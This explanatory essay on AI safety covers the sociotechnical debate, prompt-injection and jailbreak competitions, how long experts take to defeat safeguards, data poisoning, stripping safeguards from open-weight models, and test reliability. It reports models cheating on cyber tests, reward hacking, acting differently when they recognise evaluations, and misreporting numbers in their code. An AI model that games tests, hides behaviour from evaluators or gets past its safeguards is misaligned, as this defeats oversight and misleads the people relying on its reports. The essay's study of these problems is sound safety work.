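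The normative argument also applies to governments. According to Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety*, officials can present limits on the supply of advanced chips as a safety measure, although rising tension with China may increase the danger to humanity as much as reduce it. Calling the limits "safety" makes it harder to see that they are a political choice.

Still, engineers don't need to wait for society to agree on everything. They can improve a chatbot's refusals to explain how to make a dangerous virus even while people disagree about abortion. A public constitution also depends on technical work, because developers have to train a model to follow the public's rules just as they train it to follow their own, and jailbreaks can get around either set of rules.

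### Harm from systems that work

Since 2016, US law has required home health aides whose work is funded by Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, to log their tasks in an app that tracks their location. Lawmakers hoped to reduce fraud and waste. Chen and Metcalf report that the app made care worse. They point out that much of an aide's work cannot be divided into discrete tasks, and aides felt they were under surveillance. Some of the trouble came from poor design and maintenance, which better engineering could fix, but a perfect version of the app would track aides even more closely.

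Several of the larger harms from AI arise because a model works well. If a translation agency replaces 20 translators with a model, it can do so because the model translates well. Correcting the model's remaining mistakes would let the agency replace more translators.

Dependence on AI can also grow as the technology improves. A hospital that gets good answers from a model has less reason to keep staff who could manage without it. Dobbe worries particularly about organisations that build on models from a few large companies. The people who write the software are then far from the people who know the work, who may lose control over how a vital service operates. Improvements in AI can also concentrate power, since a company with a better product attracts more customers and money, which it can spend on more computing power and researchers.

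Technical choices can still affect these outcomes. For instance, a developer can design a tutoring program that makes pupils do their own work, or release a model's weights so that customers depend less on one supplier. But developers need a reason to make such choices, and the most profitable design may be the one people find hardest to give up.

The scope argument is persuasive about the limits of technical safeguards, but less so about what the word "safety" should cover. Leveson and Thomas define a loss as anything that stakeholders find unacceptable, including "loss of customer satisfaction". This flexible definition suits an engineer with a particular client, but applied to a whole society, it would make almost any economic change unsafe for somebody. Machine translation, for example, takes work from translators but gives customers cheaper translations. Governments can protect translators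 through employment law and retraining, and limit a company's power through competition law, without first deciding that a translation model is unsafe.

### Is the idea too vague to use?

The word "sociotechnical" covers a lot. In *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment*, Dönmez and Falenska (2026) examined research on making language models behave in socially desirable ways. They searched 37,260 abstracts for relevant terms and, after further sorting, identified 281 papers they considered sociotechnical. Three readers then labelled the target behaviour in each paper, and the label they used most often was "underspecified".

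Dönmez and Falenska chose which papers to call sociotechnical, so their survey doesn't show how the papers themselves used the word. But their selection shows how broadly it can be applied. It includes papers on moral beliefs and cultural differences, 32 on jailbreaks and similar safety problems, and 17 on keeping a model's answers factual and consistent. The people who reviewed the papers worked mainly from titles and abstracts, and some papers may have been clearer in their full text.

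The readers found that authors also used "safety" and "fairness" in substantially different ways. An engineer who promises a "safe" model therefore needs to explain what that means, just as a sociologist who asks for a "sociotechnical" one does.

Chen and Metcalf try to make the approach practical by having policymakers ask what systems surround the technology, what problem it can solve, and what inequalities of power are involved. The second question could have helped with the home care app, because lawmakers might have asked whether tracking aides would improve care before requiring the tracking. The question about power is harder to use, since some inequality is present almost everywhere and the brief gives no way to tell how much is too much.

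STPA is far more specific, and in the calendar example it produced rules precise enough for a computer to check. For AI companies with no structured method of this kind, *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) recommends a trial in which one or two people analyse a single threat. Someone who already works in system safety could learn the method within a few weeks. Kroll and colleagues point out that a detailed analysis has its own danger, because people may assume that a system that passes is safe. The analysis is valid only for the part of the world that the analyst chose to include.

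### Does it distract from catastrophe?

Some people worry that if AI safety includes wages, bias and electricity use, less money and attention will go to preventing disasters that could kill millions. The worry has some basis, since Kroll and colleagues reject the idea of AI "as a disaster in itself" and say that talk of hypothetical inventions distracts from harm in real systems. This is a weak point in their paper, because engineers are supposed to consider accidents that haven't happened yet. Research on losing control of AI agents is also not purely about hypothetical machines, as the United Nations' scientific panel reports that agents already violate instructions in some cases.

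But the sociotechnical approach does not require this dismissal. Lazar and Nelson wrote about both current and potential dangers. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) applies STPA and related methods to a coding agent inside an AI company. It finds that companies' published safety plans describe some important duties without specifying who must carry them out, a gap that testing only the agent would not have revealed.

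Some people known for working on catastrophic risk support similar ideas. In *Safety isn't safety without a social model*, a post on a forum for alignment researchers, Critch (2024) argues that no field of technical research, including alignment, is sure to help humanity regardless of how people apply it. For example, a method that makes a model reliably obedient is beneficial if a hospital controls the model but harmful if a dictator does.

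Curtis, Iyer and colleagues (2025) include researchers from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI, and others who study the effects of technology on society. In *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety*, they acknowledge past conflict between people with different priorities but find "significant overlap" in what those people want. Even with shared aims, a funder with money for only one project must still choose between, for example, better defences against biological weapons and a study of home health aides, and calling the work "sociotechnical" doesn't show which to fund.

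### Does it slow useful technology?

Sociotechnical analysis sometimes delays useful AI systems. *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022) reports interviews with 30 people in the industry about using System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) and an older method to manage social and ethical risks. The methods could give the work useful structure, but they were hard to fit into the industry's fast pace. An analysis may also advise against using AI for a task at all, and if the tool would have worked, people lose its benefits. Even a delay can do harm, since a hospital that spends an extra year studying a good diagnostic system may fail patients whom the system could have helped.

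Ignoring the people who use a system can also cause delays. Chen and Metcalf describe Sepsis Watch, a program at Duke University Hospital that helps staff detect sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Its designers had thought carefully about how doctors make a diagnosis, but not about the nurses, who did most of the work of using the program and explaining its results. The nurses and other staff had to invent new ways of working before the program was effective. A designer who had spent a few days on the ward might have spared them some of this work.

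Technology companies already accept delays for the sake of reliability. Kroll and colleagues describe site reliability engineering, the practice of keeping large online services running. A company decides in advance how much failure it will tolerate, an amount engineers call an error budget. If a service must be available 99.9% of the time, it can be down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. Once the service has used up those minutes, engineers can hold back new features until it is stable. Managers can usually overrule them, but they have to explain why afterwards.

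In principle, a company could set a similar budget for harm to users or the public. But error budgets work because failure is expensive for the company itself. An online shop loses sales within minutes when its website goes down, while the maker of a home care app may lose nothing when the app wears out an aide. Kroll and colleagues therefore expect that pressure for safety in such cases will have to come from outside, for example through regulation.

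## Do safeguards hold against deliberate misuse?

It is hard to count how often people get past a chatbot's safeguards, because those who succeed have good reason to keep quiet. Most of the evidence therefore comes from people who attack AI systems with permission and report what they find.

Experts nearly always find a way past a model's safeguards. This can now take them hours instead of minutes on the best-defended hosted models, but the safeguards on open-weight models are usually easy to remove.

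### Sixty thousand successful attacks

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a public competition in which almost 2,000 people tried to make AI agents running on 22 leading models break their rules. More than 62,000 of about 1.8 million attempts succeeded, and every model failed repeatedly on every type of forbidden behaviour.

The attacks were prompt injections, meaning inputs written to make a model ignore its safeguards or instructions. In a direct injection, the attacker is the user. In an indirect one, the attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read, such as a web page, and the user may be the victim. For example, an agent that sorts someone's email might open a message with hidden instructions to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. Participants had more success with indirect attacks, perhaps because an agent can't do its job without reading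 other people's text.

About 3.4% of attempts in the competition worked. This low rate makes the defences look stronger than they were, because competitors try many kinds of attack and their failures stop mattering once somebody finds one that works. The successful attacks also worked on models that hadn't been in the competition. Attackers could get a model to show between 20% and 60% of the forbidden behaviours with a single query, and close to 100% for most models with ten.

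A later competition gives a modest sign of progress. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports that the organisers sought up to nine successful attacks for each pairing of a model with one of 41 forbidden behaviours. Some pairings had none, whereas in the earlier competition every model had failed on every behaviour. However, the tasks and models had changed, and the organisers still collected a set of 2,679 working attacks.

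### What "half within ten attempts" means

Bengio and colleagues compiled developers' own figures on prompt injection for major models released between April 2024 and July 2025. The attacks' success rate fell slightly, but attackers with ten attempts still succeeded about half the time.

If every attempt had the same chance of success and no attempt affected another, a 0.5 probability of ten failures in a row would mean that each attempt had a 0.5^(1/10), or about 0.933, probability of failing and about a 7% chance of succeeding. A hundred attempts are ten batches of ten, so they would all fail with a probability of 0.5^10, or 1 in 1,024. The attacker would therefore have about a 99.9% chance of succeeding at least once in a hundred attempts.

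Real attempts aren't independent, mainly because some targets are much harder than others. Suppose each attempt has a 30% chance of success on half of the forbidden tasks and no chance on the other half. An attacker who picks a task at random and makes ten attempts at it succeeds 49% of the time, which is quite close to the developers' figure. But after 100 attempts, the success rate is only 50%, because the remaining failures are all on tasks where no attempt can succeed. Someone who keeps trying small variations on one bad idea will also do worse than the simple calculation predicts.

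Attackers also learn from their failures, so the tenth attempt may be much better than the first. A method that works once will often work again, and its inventor can share it with people who couldn't have found it themselves. The company can limit how many attempts an attacker gets by closing accounts that keep setting off its filters.

These figures also shouldn't be applied to every type of misuse, because they are for prompt injection. Developers put their strongest filters on requests for help with weapons, where Anthropic's testers found one serious flaw in about 198,000 attempts.

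### From ten minutes to seven hours

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures safeguards by how long its experts need to defeat them. By December 2025, when it published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI had found universal jailbreaks for every system it had tested. The answers it extracted were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards.

However, AISI estimates that the effort needed to get past safeguards rose about 40-fold between two models released six months apart. For the first model, an expert needed 10 minutes to find and use a publicly known weakness that produced answers about biological misuse. For the second, the same job took more than 7 hours and required a new method.

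That is a comparison of two models, not an average, in one of the most heavily defended subjects. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on AISI's work, Davies (2025) contrasts 5 hours for biological misuse with 10 minutes for other harmful content. Simple, widely available jailbreaks still worked on some recent systems, and others answered certain malicious requests without any jailbreak.

Attackers can choose their target, so the weakest system that is good enough for the job matters more than the average system. If five companies offer equally useful models, and four take seven hours to break but the fifth takes less, an attacker needs only the time it takes to break the fifth.

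More capable models are not necessarily harder to trick. AISI compared models' scores on a test of scientific knowledge with how well they resisted attacks, and found that capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance. A more capable model can even be easier to attack if it can decode text that its monitoring software cannot. In Anthropic's experiments, larger classifiers were harder to fool, so better AI can make better safeguards, but only if a company spends the money to build them. AISI likewise attributes the strength of safeguards mostly to the effort developers put in. The improvement in 2025 therefore resulted largely from companies' decisions, and different decisions could reverse it.

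In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. The hours an expert needs to find a jailbreak are a less useful measure of a safeguard's strength once a computer can do much of the searching, because an attacker may need the expert only once, to build the tool.

### The dispute over Claude Fable 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with what it called the strongest safeguards it had ever applied to a model. It released Claude Mythos 5, a version with fewer restrictions, only to selected organisations. The company had moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on the safeguards. It set the safeguards to block many requests that were probably harmless, and expected them to trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions, according to its launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude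 Mythos 5* (2026).

A security researcher got past the filters in less than 48 hours and extracted guides to cyber attacks and chemical processes, according to Europa Press' *Vulneran la seguridad de Claude Fable 5 en menos de 48 horas* (2026). Separately, researchers at Amazon got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code that exploited one of them. On 12 June, after learning of the Amazon report, the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

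Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the jailbreak was minor. The company found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the conclusion had some outside support. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, read the Amazon report and said the researchers had asked questions that ordinary defenders would ask. She thinks AI models have to answer such questions for defenders to keep up with attackers.

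Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that users got the model back on 1 July, 19 days after the suspension. The fix was quick and applied to all users, but blocking 99% of attempts with a known technique is little evidence that the classifier will block the next one. Anthropic concedes that making any model fully robust is "probably impossible".

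The company also reported on 30 June that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, but by then the public had been able to use the model for only three days. Its successor, Fable 5.1, came out in September. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety document published with that model, describes tests from before the release and reports that the company has found no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak. "Critical" is the top level of a scale that Anthropic drafted, so a jailbreak could do real damage and still be rated below it.

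Fable 5.1 also lets all users look for vulnerabilities in source code. Some uses that counted as jailbreaks in June were therefore allowed by September. Attack success rates depend on what a company chooses to forbid, so a company can lower its rate by forbidding less.

The trend that AISI measured probably continued into 2026 for the best-defended models, since finding a serious flaw in them seems to take more and more work. But the 2026 evidence consists of company statements, news reports and an automated attack, none of which gives a figure comparable to AISI's ten minutes and seven hours. Anthropic still offers a guarded model to the public and a less restricted one to vetted organisations (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). It evidently trusts its filters enough to release a model publicly, but not enough to give everyone access to all of its capabilities.

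### Harmless-looking pieces

All these success rates count cases in which a model does something forbidden. Someone who splits a harmful task into pieces may never need the model to do anything forbidden, as in the simple example of the two questions about a car's ignition.

Suppose a filter catches 95% of requests for a complete harmful task, but only 2% of requests for any one of the ten pieces that make it up. If the filter's decisions are independent, all ten pieces get through 82% of the time, compared with 5% for the complete request. A company could make the filter stricter to catch more of the pieces, but it would then also block many honest people who want only one of them. Anthropic accepted some of this overblocking with Fable 5, whose filters blocked many requests that they would ideally have let through.

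Splitting a task requires the attacker to know which pieces it consists of, phrase each one innocently, and combine the answers correctly. A trained biologist might manage this, but a beginner who could do it might not need much help. So the method is most useful to the people with some training who already worry biosecurity experts.

If an attacker splits a harmful task into separate requests, account monitoring can connect them, unless the attacker spreads them over several accounts or companies. The attacker can also take the openly harmful requests to an open-weight model that has no safeguards, and use the stronger hosted model only for the difficult, innocent-looking ones. This misuse is very hard to count, because a company that fails to connect the requests will record each one as normal.

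### Poisoned training data

Some attacks begin before a model exists. In data poisoning, an attacker plants documents where a developer is likely to collect them for training. The model then behaves normally until someone enters a particular prompt, which triggers behaviour the developer didn't want.

Bengio and colleagues report that as few as 250 malicious documents can be enough to poison a model, regardless of its size. Training sets contain at least hundreds of millions of documents, and even in a set of 100 million, 250 would be 1 in 400,000. The attacker apparently doesn't need to add more documents as training sets grow. AISI, which worked on the research with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, concluded that such attacks may be easier than people had believed.

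A developer's usual tests are unlikely to reveal the planted behaviour, because the testers don't know the trigger. Still, the attacker has to get the documents past the developer's data checks and then find a use for the behaviour. Making a model misbehave in response to a certain phrase is very different from teaching it to build weapons.

A small amount of bad training can have broad effects, though. Researchers trained models further on insecure computer code, and the models then gave malicious advice on unrelated subjects. Bengio and colleagues take results like these as some evidence that safeguards are becoming easier to defeat relative to the effort of building them. AISI's seven-hour result suggests the opposite. Both can be right, because a filter that makes it harder to extract a virus recipe doesn't protect against documents planted in the training data.

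### Models that anyone can download

Most of the defences so far depend on the developer controlling the computers that run the model. Someone who runs an open-weight model on a private machine can leave out the filters, and the developer never sees the conversations. If someone discovers a dangerous weakness after 10,000 people have downloaded the weights, the developer can publish a safer version but can't delete the existing copies.

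The remaining protections are inside the weights, and most are fragile. AISI found that basic techniques can remove a model's trained tendency to refuse with few resources. Davies estimates that open-weight models are about 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones.

Unlearning is meant to go further than refusal by suppressing the dangerous knowledge itself. According to Bengio and colleagues, training the model on fewer than 100 examples can reverse it, probably because unlearning leaves most of the knowledge in place and changes the model's behaviour only superficially.

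### Leaving the knowledge out

Knowledge that a model never had should be harder to restore. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, some on ordinary data and others on data without material related to biological threats.

Checking hundreds of millions of documents carefully would have taken a lot of computing, so the researchers first searched for a list of suspicious terms and set aside any document that contained at least two of them. The strictest version of the filter removed all of these documents, which made up 8.4% of those in the main stage of training. In a milder version, a classifier checked some of them more closely and restored the harmless ones. The filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

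The researchers then tested the models' knowledge with biology questions that are related to weapons but harmless in themselves. When the models had to answer without a list of options, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their general abilities didn't suffer.

Next, the researchers tried to restore the knowledge by training the models for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens (pieces of words) of relevant scientific text. The filtered models resisted this training more than ten times as long as models protected by later training. They also kept their protection after training on encyclopedia articles unrelated to biology. The same training quickly undid circuit breaking, the main rival method, which is meant to scramble a model's internal processing of harmful material.

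But the filtered models could still use dangerous information if someone gave it to them, and they did well on questions that came with a scientific abstract containing the answer. An agent with web access can fetch such text itself. Circuit breaking helped defend against supplied text, and the two methods together resisted a wider range of attacks than either alone. No defense resisted an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the text.

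These results are encouraging, with two reservations. The unfiltered model scored only about 50% on the main multiple-choice test, where guessing gets 25%, so it had less knowledge to remove than a leading model. The attack was also cheap, taking about 17 hours on two high-end chips, or roughly $100 if each chip rented for $3 an hour. Surviving it is a great improvement on a safeguard that 100 examples can defeat, but a serious attacker can spend far more.

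Newer evidence from a related field is less favourable. Biologists use protein language models, which learn from protein sequences and which developers often release openly. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) removed viral proteins from the training data of such models. The models became noticeably worse at tasks involving viruses, especially viruses that infect humans, but stayed good at most other tasks. The researchers then restored the lost performance by training the models on proteins from the missing virus families, which cost about $80 for the largest models.

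*Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* likewise reports that further training can quickly restore excluded knowledge in some cases, and that a filtered model may contain signs of that knowledge even before retraining.

It isn't clear why recovery was harder with the language models. A protein model may infer a lot about viruses from other proteins, whereas teaching a language model virology may require more background material. Size may also matter, since recovery took more resources in larger protein models, and the largest of them had less than half as many parameters as the models in *Deep Ignorance*.

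Either way, the result matters because developers have sometimes used filtering to justify an open release, as AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) points out. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* says that filtering slows or deters attackers but does not stop them. It also warns that language models can help people remove the safeguards from biological models. If so, both the skill and the money needed for an $80 attack will fall.

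### How long hosted safeguards can delay misuse

A filter on the best hosted model protects people only until an equally capable model is available without one. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones. In July 2026, AISI found that the recent open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on cyber security as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. Through most of 2025, that gap had been 6 to 10 months.

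So even if a developer perfectly guards a new ability in January, anyone may be able to download something similar by the summer. AISI still thinks the delay is valuable because it gives software companies time to repair their products and governments time to prepare. It calls the time between defenders learning of an ability and attackers being able to use it an "adaptation buffer". Half a year is long enough to fix many software bugs, but probably not to build a vaccine factory or pass a law on DNA screening.

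The delay also depends on open models staying behind closed models. They could catch up, or their developers could withhold the most dangerous ones. AISI and its American counterpart found that another open model, Kimi K3, trailed the leading US closed models on cyber tasks.

### The marginal-risk debate

Supporters of open release argue that the right measure is marginal risk. If a person can already get the same help from a library, a search engine or an older model, publishing one more model adds little danger. Open release also lets researchers examine a model in ways that a company's website doesn't allow, lets hospitals run it without sending patients' data elsewhere, and leaves a few large companies with less control over an important technology. O'Brien and colleagues released their own models and data so that others could study filtering.

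Developers of closed models use the same reasoning when it helps their case. Anthropic defended Fable 5 by showing that weaker models could do what the Amazon researchers had made it do. Soon afterwards, it published a draft severity scale that gives the lowest rating to any jailbreak that adds nothing to attackers' existing tools, regardless of other factors. Its example is Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw in December 2021, before any other tool could, would have been severe, but it would score zero today because every security scanner detects Log4Shell.

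That is a sensible way to rate a single jailbreak, but it causes problems as a rule for releases, because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. Suppose a beginner has a 1 in 1,000 chance of making a biological weapon with the best model available, and a regulator allows any new model that raises the chance by no more than a tenth. If each release raises it by the full tenth, the chance is 1.1 in 1,000 after the first release and 6.7 in 1,000 after 20, even though every release passed the test.

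Critics of the marginal-risk argument would therefore compare new models with a fixed baseline, such as the world before any of these models existed. This captures the gradual rise in risk but can be misleading about individual releases. If nine equally capable models are already on people's computers, blocking the tenth won't bring back the earlier world. It seems best to use the current baseline when deciding whether one model will make a difference, and the fixed one when judging whether the policy as a whole is working.

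Improvements in hosted safeguards also make open release riskier by comparison. When an expert could break a hosted model in 10 minutes, an open model of the same ability gave attackers little they couldn't already get. If breaking the hosted model takes seven hours and a new method, the open model saves them much more work.

The argument that open-weight models add little marginal risk is already much weaker for sexual images of children. Bengio and colleagues report that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common AI tools for producing this material. A hosted service can refuse these requests and report the people who make them. The model's output is also directly harmful, whereas turning a virus recipe into a weapon takes laboratory work. The finding doesn't show how much of this material would exist if nobody had released the models, since some people would have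 found other means. But offenders mostly choose tools without working safeguards, which suggests that safeguards elsewhere hinder them.

This conclusion doesn't automatically apply to biological weapons, where an attacker needs much more than a model, or to cyber security, where defenders need many of the same abilities as attackers. Openness has to be justified separately for each kind of model. A text model that helps small companies find their own bugs may be worth some extra risk, but accepting it doesn't oblige anyone to accept an image generator whose safeguards any user can remove.

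### Measuring attackers' costs and real misuse

Better measurements could settle much of this disagreement, starting with how much time and money an attack takes. AISI's count of expert hours is a good start, but most attackers aren't AISI experts, and AISI itself cautions that getting a model to answer doesn't show that the answer is accurate or that a novice could use it. A more useful study would give people with different levels of skill the same task and record how much time and money they spent and whether the answers they got were any good. Researchers would need to repeat it every few months with the same method, because a new automated tool or a better open model can quickly change how hard an attack is. For open-weight models, they could measure how much effort it takes to restore removed knowledge, as Maiwald and colleagues did, and include models as large as the ones people actually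 download.

Knowing how hard safeguards are to bypass isn't enough to tell how many people are willing to make the effort. That also requires knowing how often misuse happens, including the cases that companies miss. A company could estimate this by having authorised testers imitate attackers from ordinary accounts, without warning the staff who look for misuse. If the staff caught 80 of 100 testers and 400 real attackers over the same period, the total number of real attackers would be about 500. This assumes that real attackers are no better at hiding than the testers, which is doubtful for the most dangerous ones, but even a rough estimate would be more useful than a list of the cases the company caught.

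Nobody can do this for open-weight models, so the evidence has to come from criminal investigations, in which police and security firms could record which AI tools, if any, they find. If they mostly found open-weight models, spending more on hosted filters would achieve little beyond the months of delay. If they mostly found hosted models that had answered a series of innocent-looking questions, better filters wouldn't help much either, and companies would do better to share information about their users. But if they found that attackers often gave up after being blocked by filters, even someone who doubts that safety can be a property of a model would have a good reason to pay for more filters.

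## Can testing show that a safeguard works?

People who trust technical safeguards and people who doubt them both rely on test results. Anthropic is confident in its filters because testers rarely beat them, while critics point to the jailbreaks that testers keep finding. If the tests are poor, their results are no reason to trust a safeguard or to give up on it.

Bengio and colleagues report that testing before release became harder in 2025 because models more often distinguished tests from real use and exploited loopholes in the tests. Dangerous abilities could therefore go unnoticed until after release. This evaluation gap between tests and real use has several causes, and fixing one often leaves the others in place.

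### Credit for the wrong skill

Some tests don't measure what they are supposed to. BrowseComp, for example, is meant to test how well a model finds obscure information on the web. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model recognised the test and decrypted the answers. That takes considerable skill, but a score that counts those answers as correct overstates how well the model searches.

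AISI had a similar problem with its cyber security tests, in which a model must find a hidden "flag" without breaking certain rules. It ran five leading models 475 times each, and all five cheated, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. Cheating rates ranged from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. Some models searched the web for answers, and some attacked systems that weren't the target. When AISI questioned the models afterwards, their answers described the cheating as wrong less than half the time. AISI says no cheating has yet got past the manual review behind its published results, but warns that reviewers may not keep up.

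Tests can also make a model look weaker than it is. Testers usually limit how much computing power an agent can use on a task, and AISI found that raising the limit changes the measured ability. Underestimating a model is probably the more dangerous mistake, since a developer may then release it without safeguards it needs.

OpenAI wants test reports to state exactly what a result is evidence for, such as what a model can do or how well a safeguard resists attack. Evaluators would also explain how they checked for cheating and for refusals that could hide an ability. These steps are sensible and take little effort, but a test can measure what it is meant to and still poorly predict what happens after release.

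### Similar scores, more mistakes

*Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) describes an experiment that trained chatbots to sound more caring. The instructions for making an answer warmer included expressing empathy and offering comfort while preserving all the facts. The warm models' error rates were 10 to 30 percentage points higher than the originals', but their scores on standard benchmarks were similar. A chatbot that used to get 10 of 100 questions wrong would now get 20 to 40 wrong. A company that changed its chatbot's tone and then reran only the benchmarks would have seen little cause for concern.

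One remedy is to test models on the things people actually ask. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI does this with old ChatGPT conversations:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations, remove information that identifies the users, and cut each one off after a message from the user.
2. Have the unreleased model write the next answer.
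3. Use another model to look for bad behaviour in the answers, including kinds that nobody has seen before.
4. Treat the rate of each behaviour as a forecast, and compare it with the real rate after release.

The researchers analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. For GPT-5.4, they fixed their forecasts for 20 kinds of bad behaviour before looking at the real rates. They also compared the method with an older test that uses prompts chosen because they had made earlier models misbehave. In the 13 cases where a behaviour's real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the new method correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall 12 times. The older test was right 7 times, which is about as good as chance.

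The forecasts of exact rates were less impressive. Most were within a factor of two to five of the real figure, but assuming no change from the previous model did about as well overall. The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", a type of reward hacking, in which a model gets credit through a shortcut instead of doing the task. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, and the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as many. They traced most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the real product, such as how the model's tools worked, which better engineering might fix.

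The method needs a supply of real conversations, which outsiders rarely have. Williams and colleagues also tried WildChat, a public collection of chats, and got weaker but still informative forecasts. More fundamentally, the user in an old conversation can't react to the new answer. If the new model gives bad advice, researchers can count it in the simulation but can't tell whether the user would have followed it.

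### What a clean result can rule out

No test can cover every future use, and for the uses it does cover, finding no cases of a behaviour only limits how common that behaviour could be. Suppose it occurs in a fraction *p* of conversations. The chance of seeing no cases in *n* random conversations is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. A tester who sees no cases in 100,000 random conversations can therefore be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 0.003%, provided the test detects every case.

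That is also roughly the lowest rate at which Williams and colleagues aimed to detect new kinds of misbehaviour. On a service with 100 million conversations a day, a rate of 0.003% would mean 3,000 cases every day. That might be acceptable if the misbehaviour were undeserved praise of a poem, but it would be disastrous if it were giving usable instructions for making a dangerous virus.

The calculation is also valid only if future conversations resemble the sample. They may differ once the company adds a feature or a hospital starts using the chatbot for a new job. Attackers deliberately make them differ by looking for the rare inputs that get past the safeguard.

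### Why aircraft have a number

Aviation regulators expect a failure that would destroy an airliner to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. Nobody can establish this by test flights alone, because the same rule of three would require 3 billion hours without such a failure, or more than 340,000 years of continuous flying by one aircraft.

Engineers instead calculate the figure from the failure rates of the parts, and add backups until it is low enough. Nuclear engineers do much the same with pumps, valves and power supplies. They also have to consider events such as floods, which could disable a pump and its backup together. The US nuclear regulator's benchmark is less than one core-damage accident in 10,000 years of a reactor's operation.

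AI developers can't yet measure the failure rate of a model's safeguards once and reuse the figure, as engineers can with a pump. A language model has no separate part for refusing virus requests that they could test on its own. Filters are separate parts, but they may fail on the same inputs as the model. Unlike a pump, a safeguard also faces attackers who study it for weaknesses, share them online and change their methods in response to it.

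The older industries' estimates can also be badly wrong, as with the aircraft batteries that malfunctioned twice in two weeks. An estimate is only as good as the engineers' list of possible failures. But the manufacturer's estimate was precise enough for those two weeks to discredit it, whereas a claim that a filter is "very effective" is too vague to disprove this way. The forecasts by Williams and colleagues are far from aviation standards, but they were precise enough for OpenAI to check them against what happened and find the 21-fold error.

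It is unreasonable to demand one-in-a-billion assurance before anyone uses a chatbot to write a cover letter. A forecast that is right to within a factor of five could be adequate for that. It is much more reasonable to ask for numbers where a single failure could kill many people, and to be cautious when nobody can provide them.

### When the model recognises the test

Testing a safeguard assumes that the model behaves in the test as it would elsewhere. AISI once put OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, in a sandbox on its research platform and tried to keep it from learning where it was. The agent still identified AISI by name, inferred a staff member's identity, and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

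AI models' ability to recognise a test, called evaluation awareness, has spread quickly. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American models within a few months. For example, the reasoning of DeepSeek's V4 Pro included a statement that a scenario was probably fictional.

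Models may behave well in a test only because they recognise it. *EvalDetectBench* (2026), which presents a way to measure this ability, points out that recognition can also make a model look worse, because the model may do something harmful if it detects that a simulation has no real consequences.

OpenAI found a gap in that second direction. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) studied agents that came across a warning, restriction or other obstacle during long tasks. It compared how often six models made the safe choice in tests and in similar situations during real use. All six made the safe choice less often in the tests.

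Hsu and Arnesen then changed what the models were told about the test. Telling them only that it was a test made no significant difference. Telling them its correct purpose shifted the results substantially in one direction, while an incorrect purpose shifted them in the other. The gap was largest for the models that most often guessed the purpose wrongly. For example, an agent might think a locked folder is a test of its persistence and break in, though it would leave the same folder alone in an ordinary office.

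*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment with a "honeypot", a task designed to tempt a model into cheating. Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with the line "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour". The rate for the older Fable 5.1 barely changed, from 57% to 53%. The Fable 5.2 result fits OpenAI's finding reasonably well, despite at first appearing to contradict it, because the added line gives the purpose of the test as well as its existence. The result comes from a couple of days' work on one task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

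The same post also reports that Fable 5.2 almost never cheated in most of peralice's honeypots, which made it look remarkably honest. On closer inspection, it had sometimes lied about the numbers in its own code, and it seemed to lie and exaggerate about as much as the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. It had mostly improved at resisting the kind of temptation used in the test.

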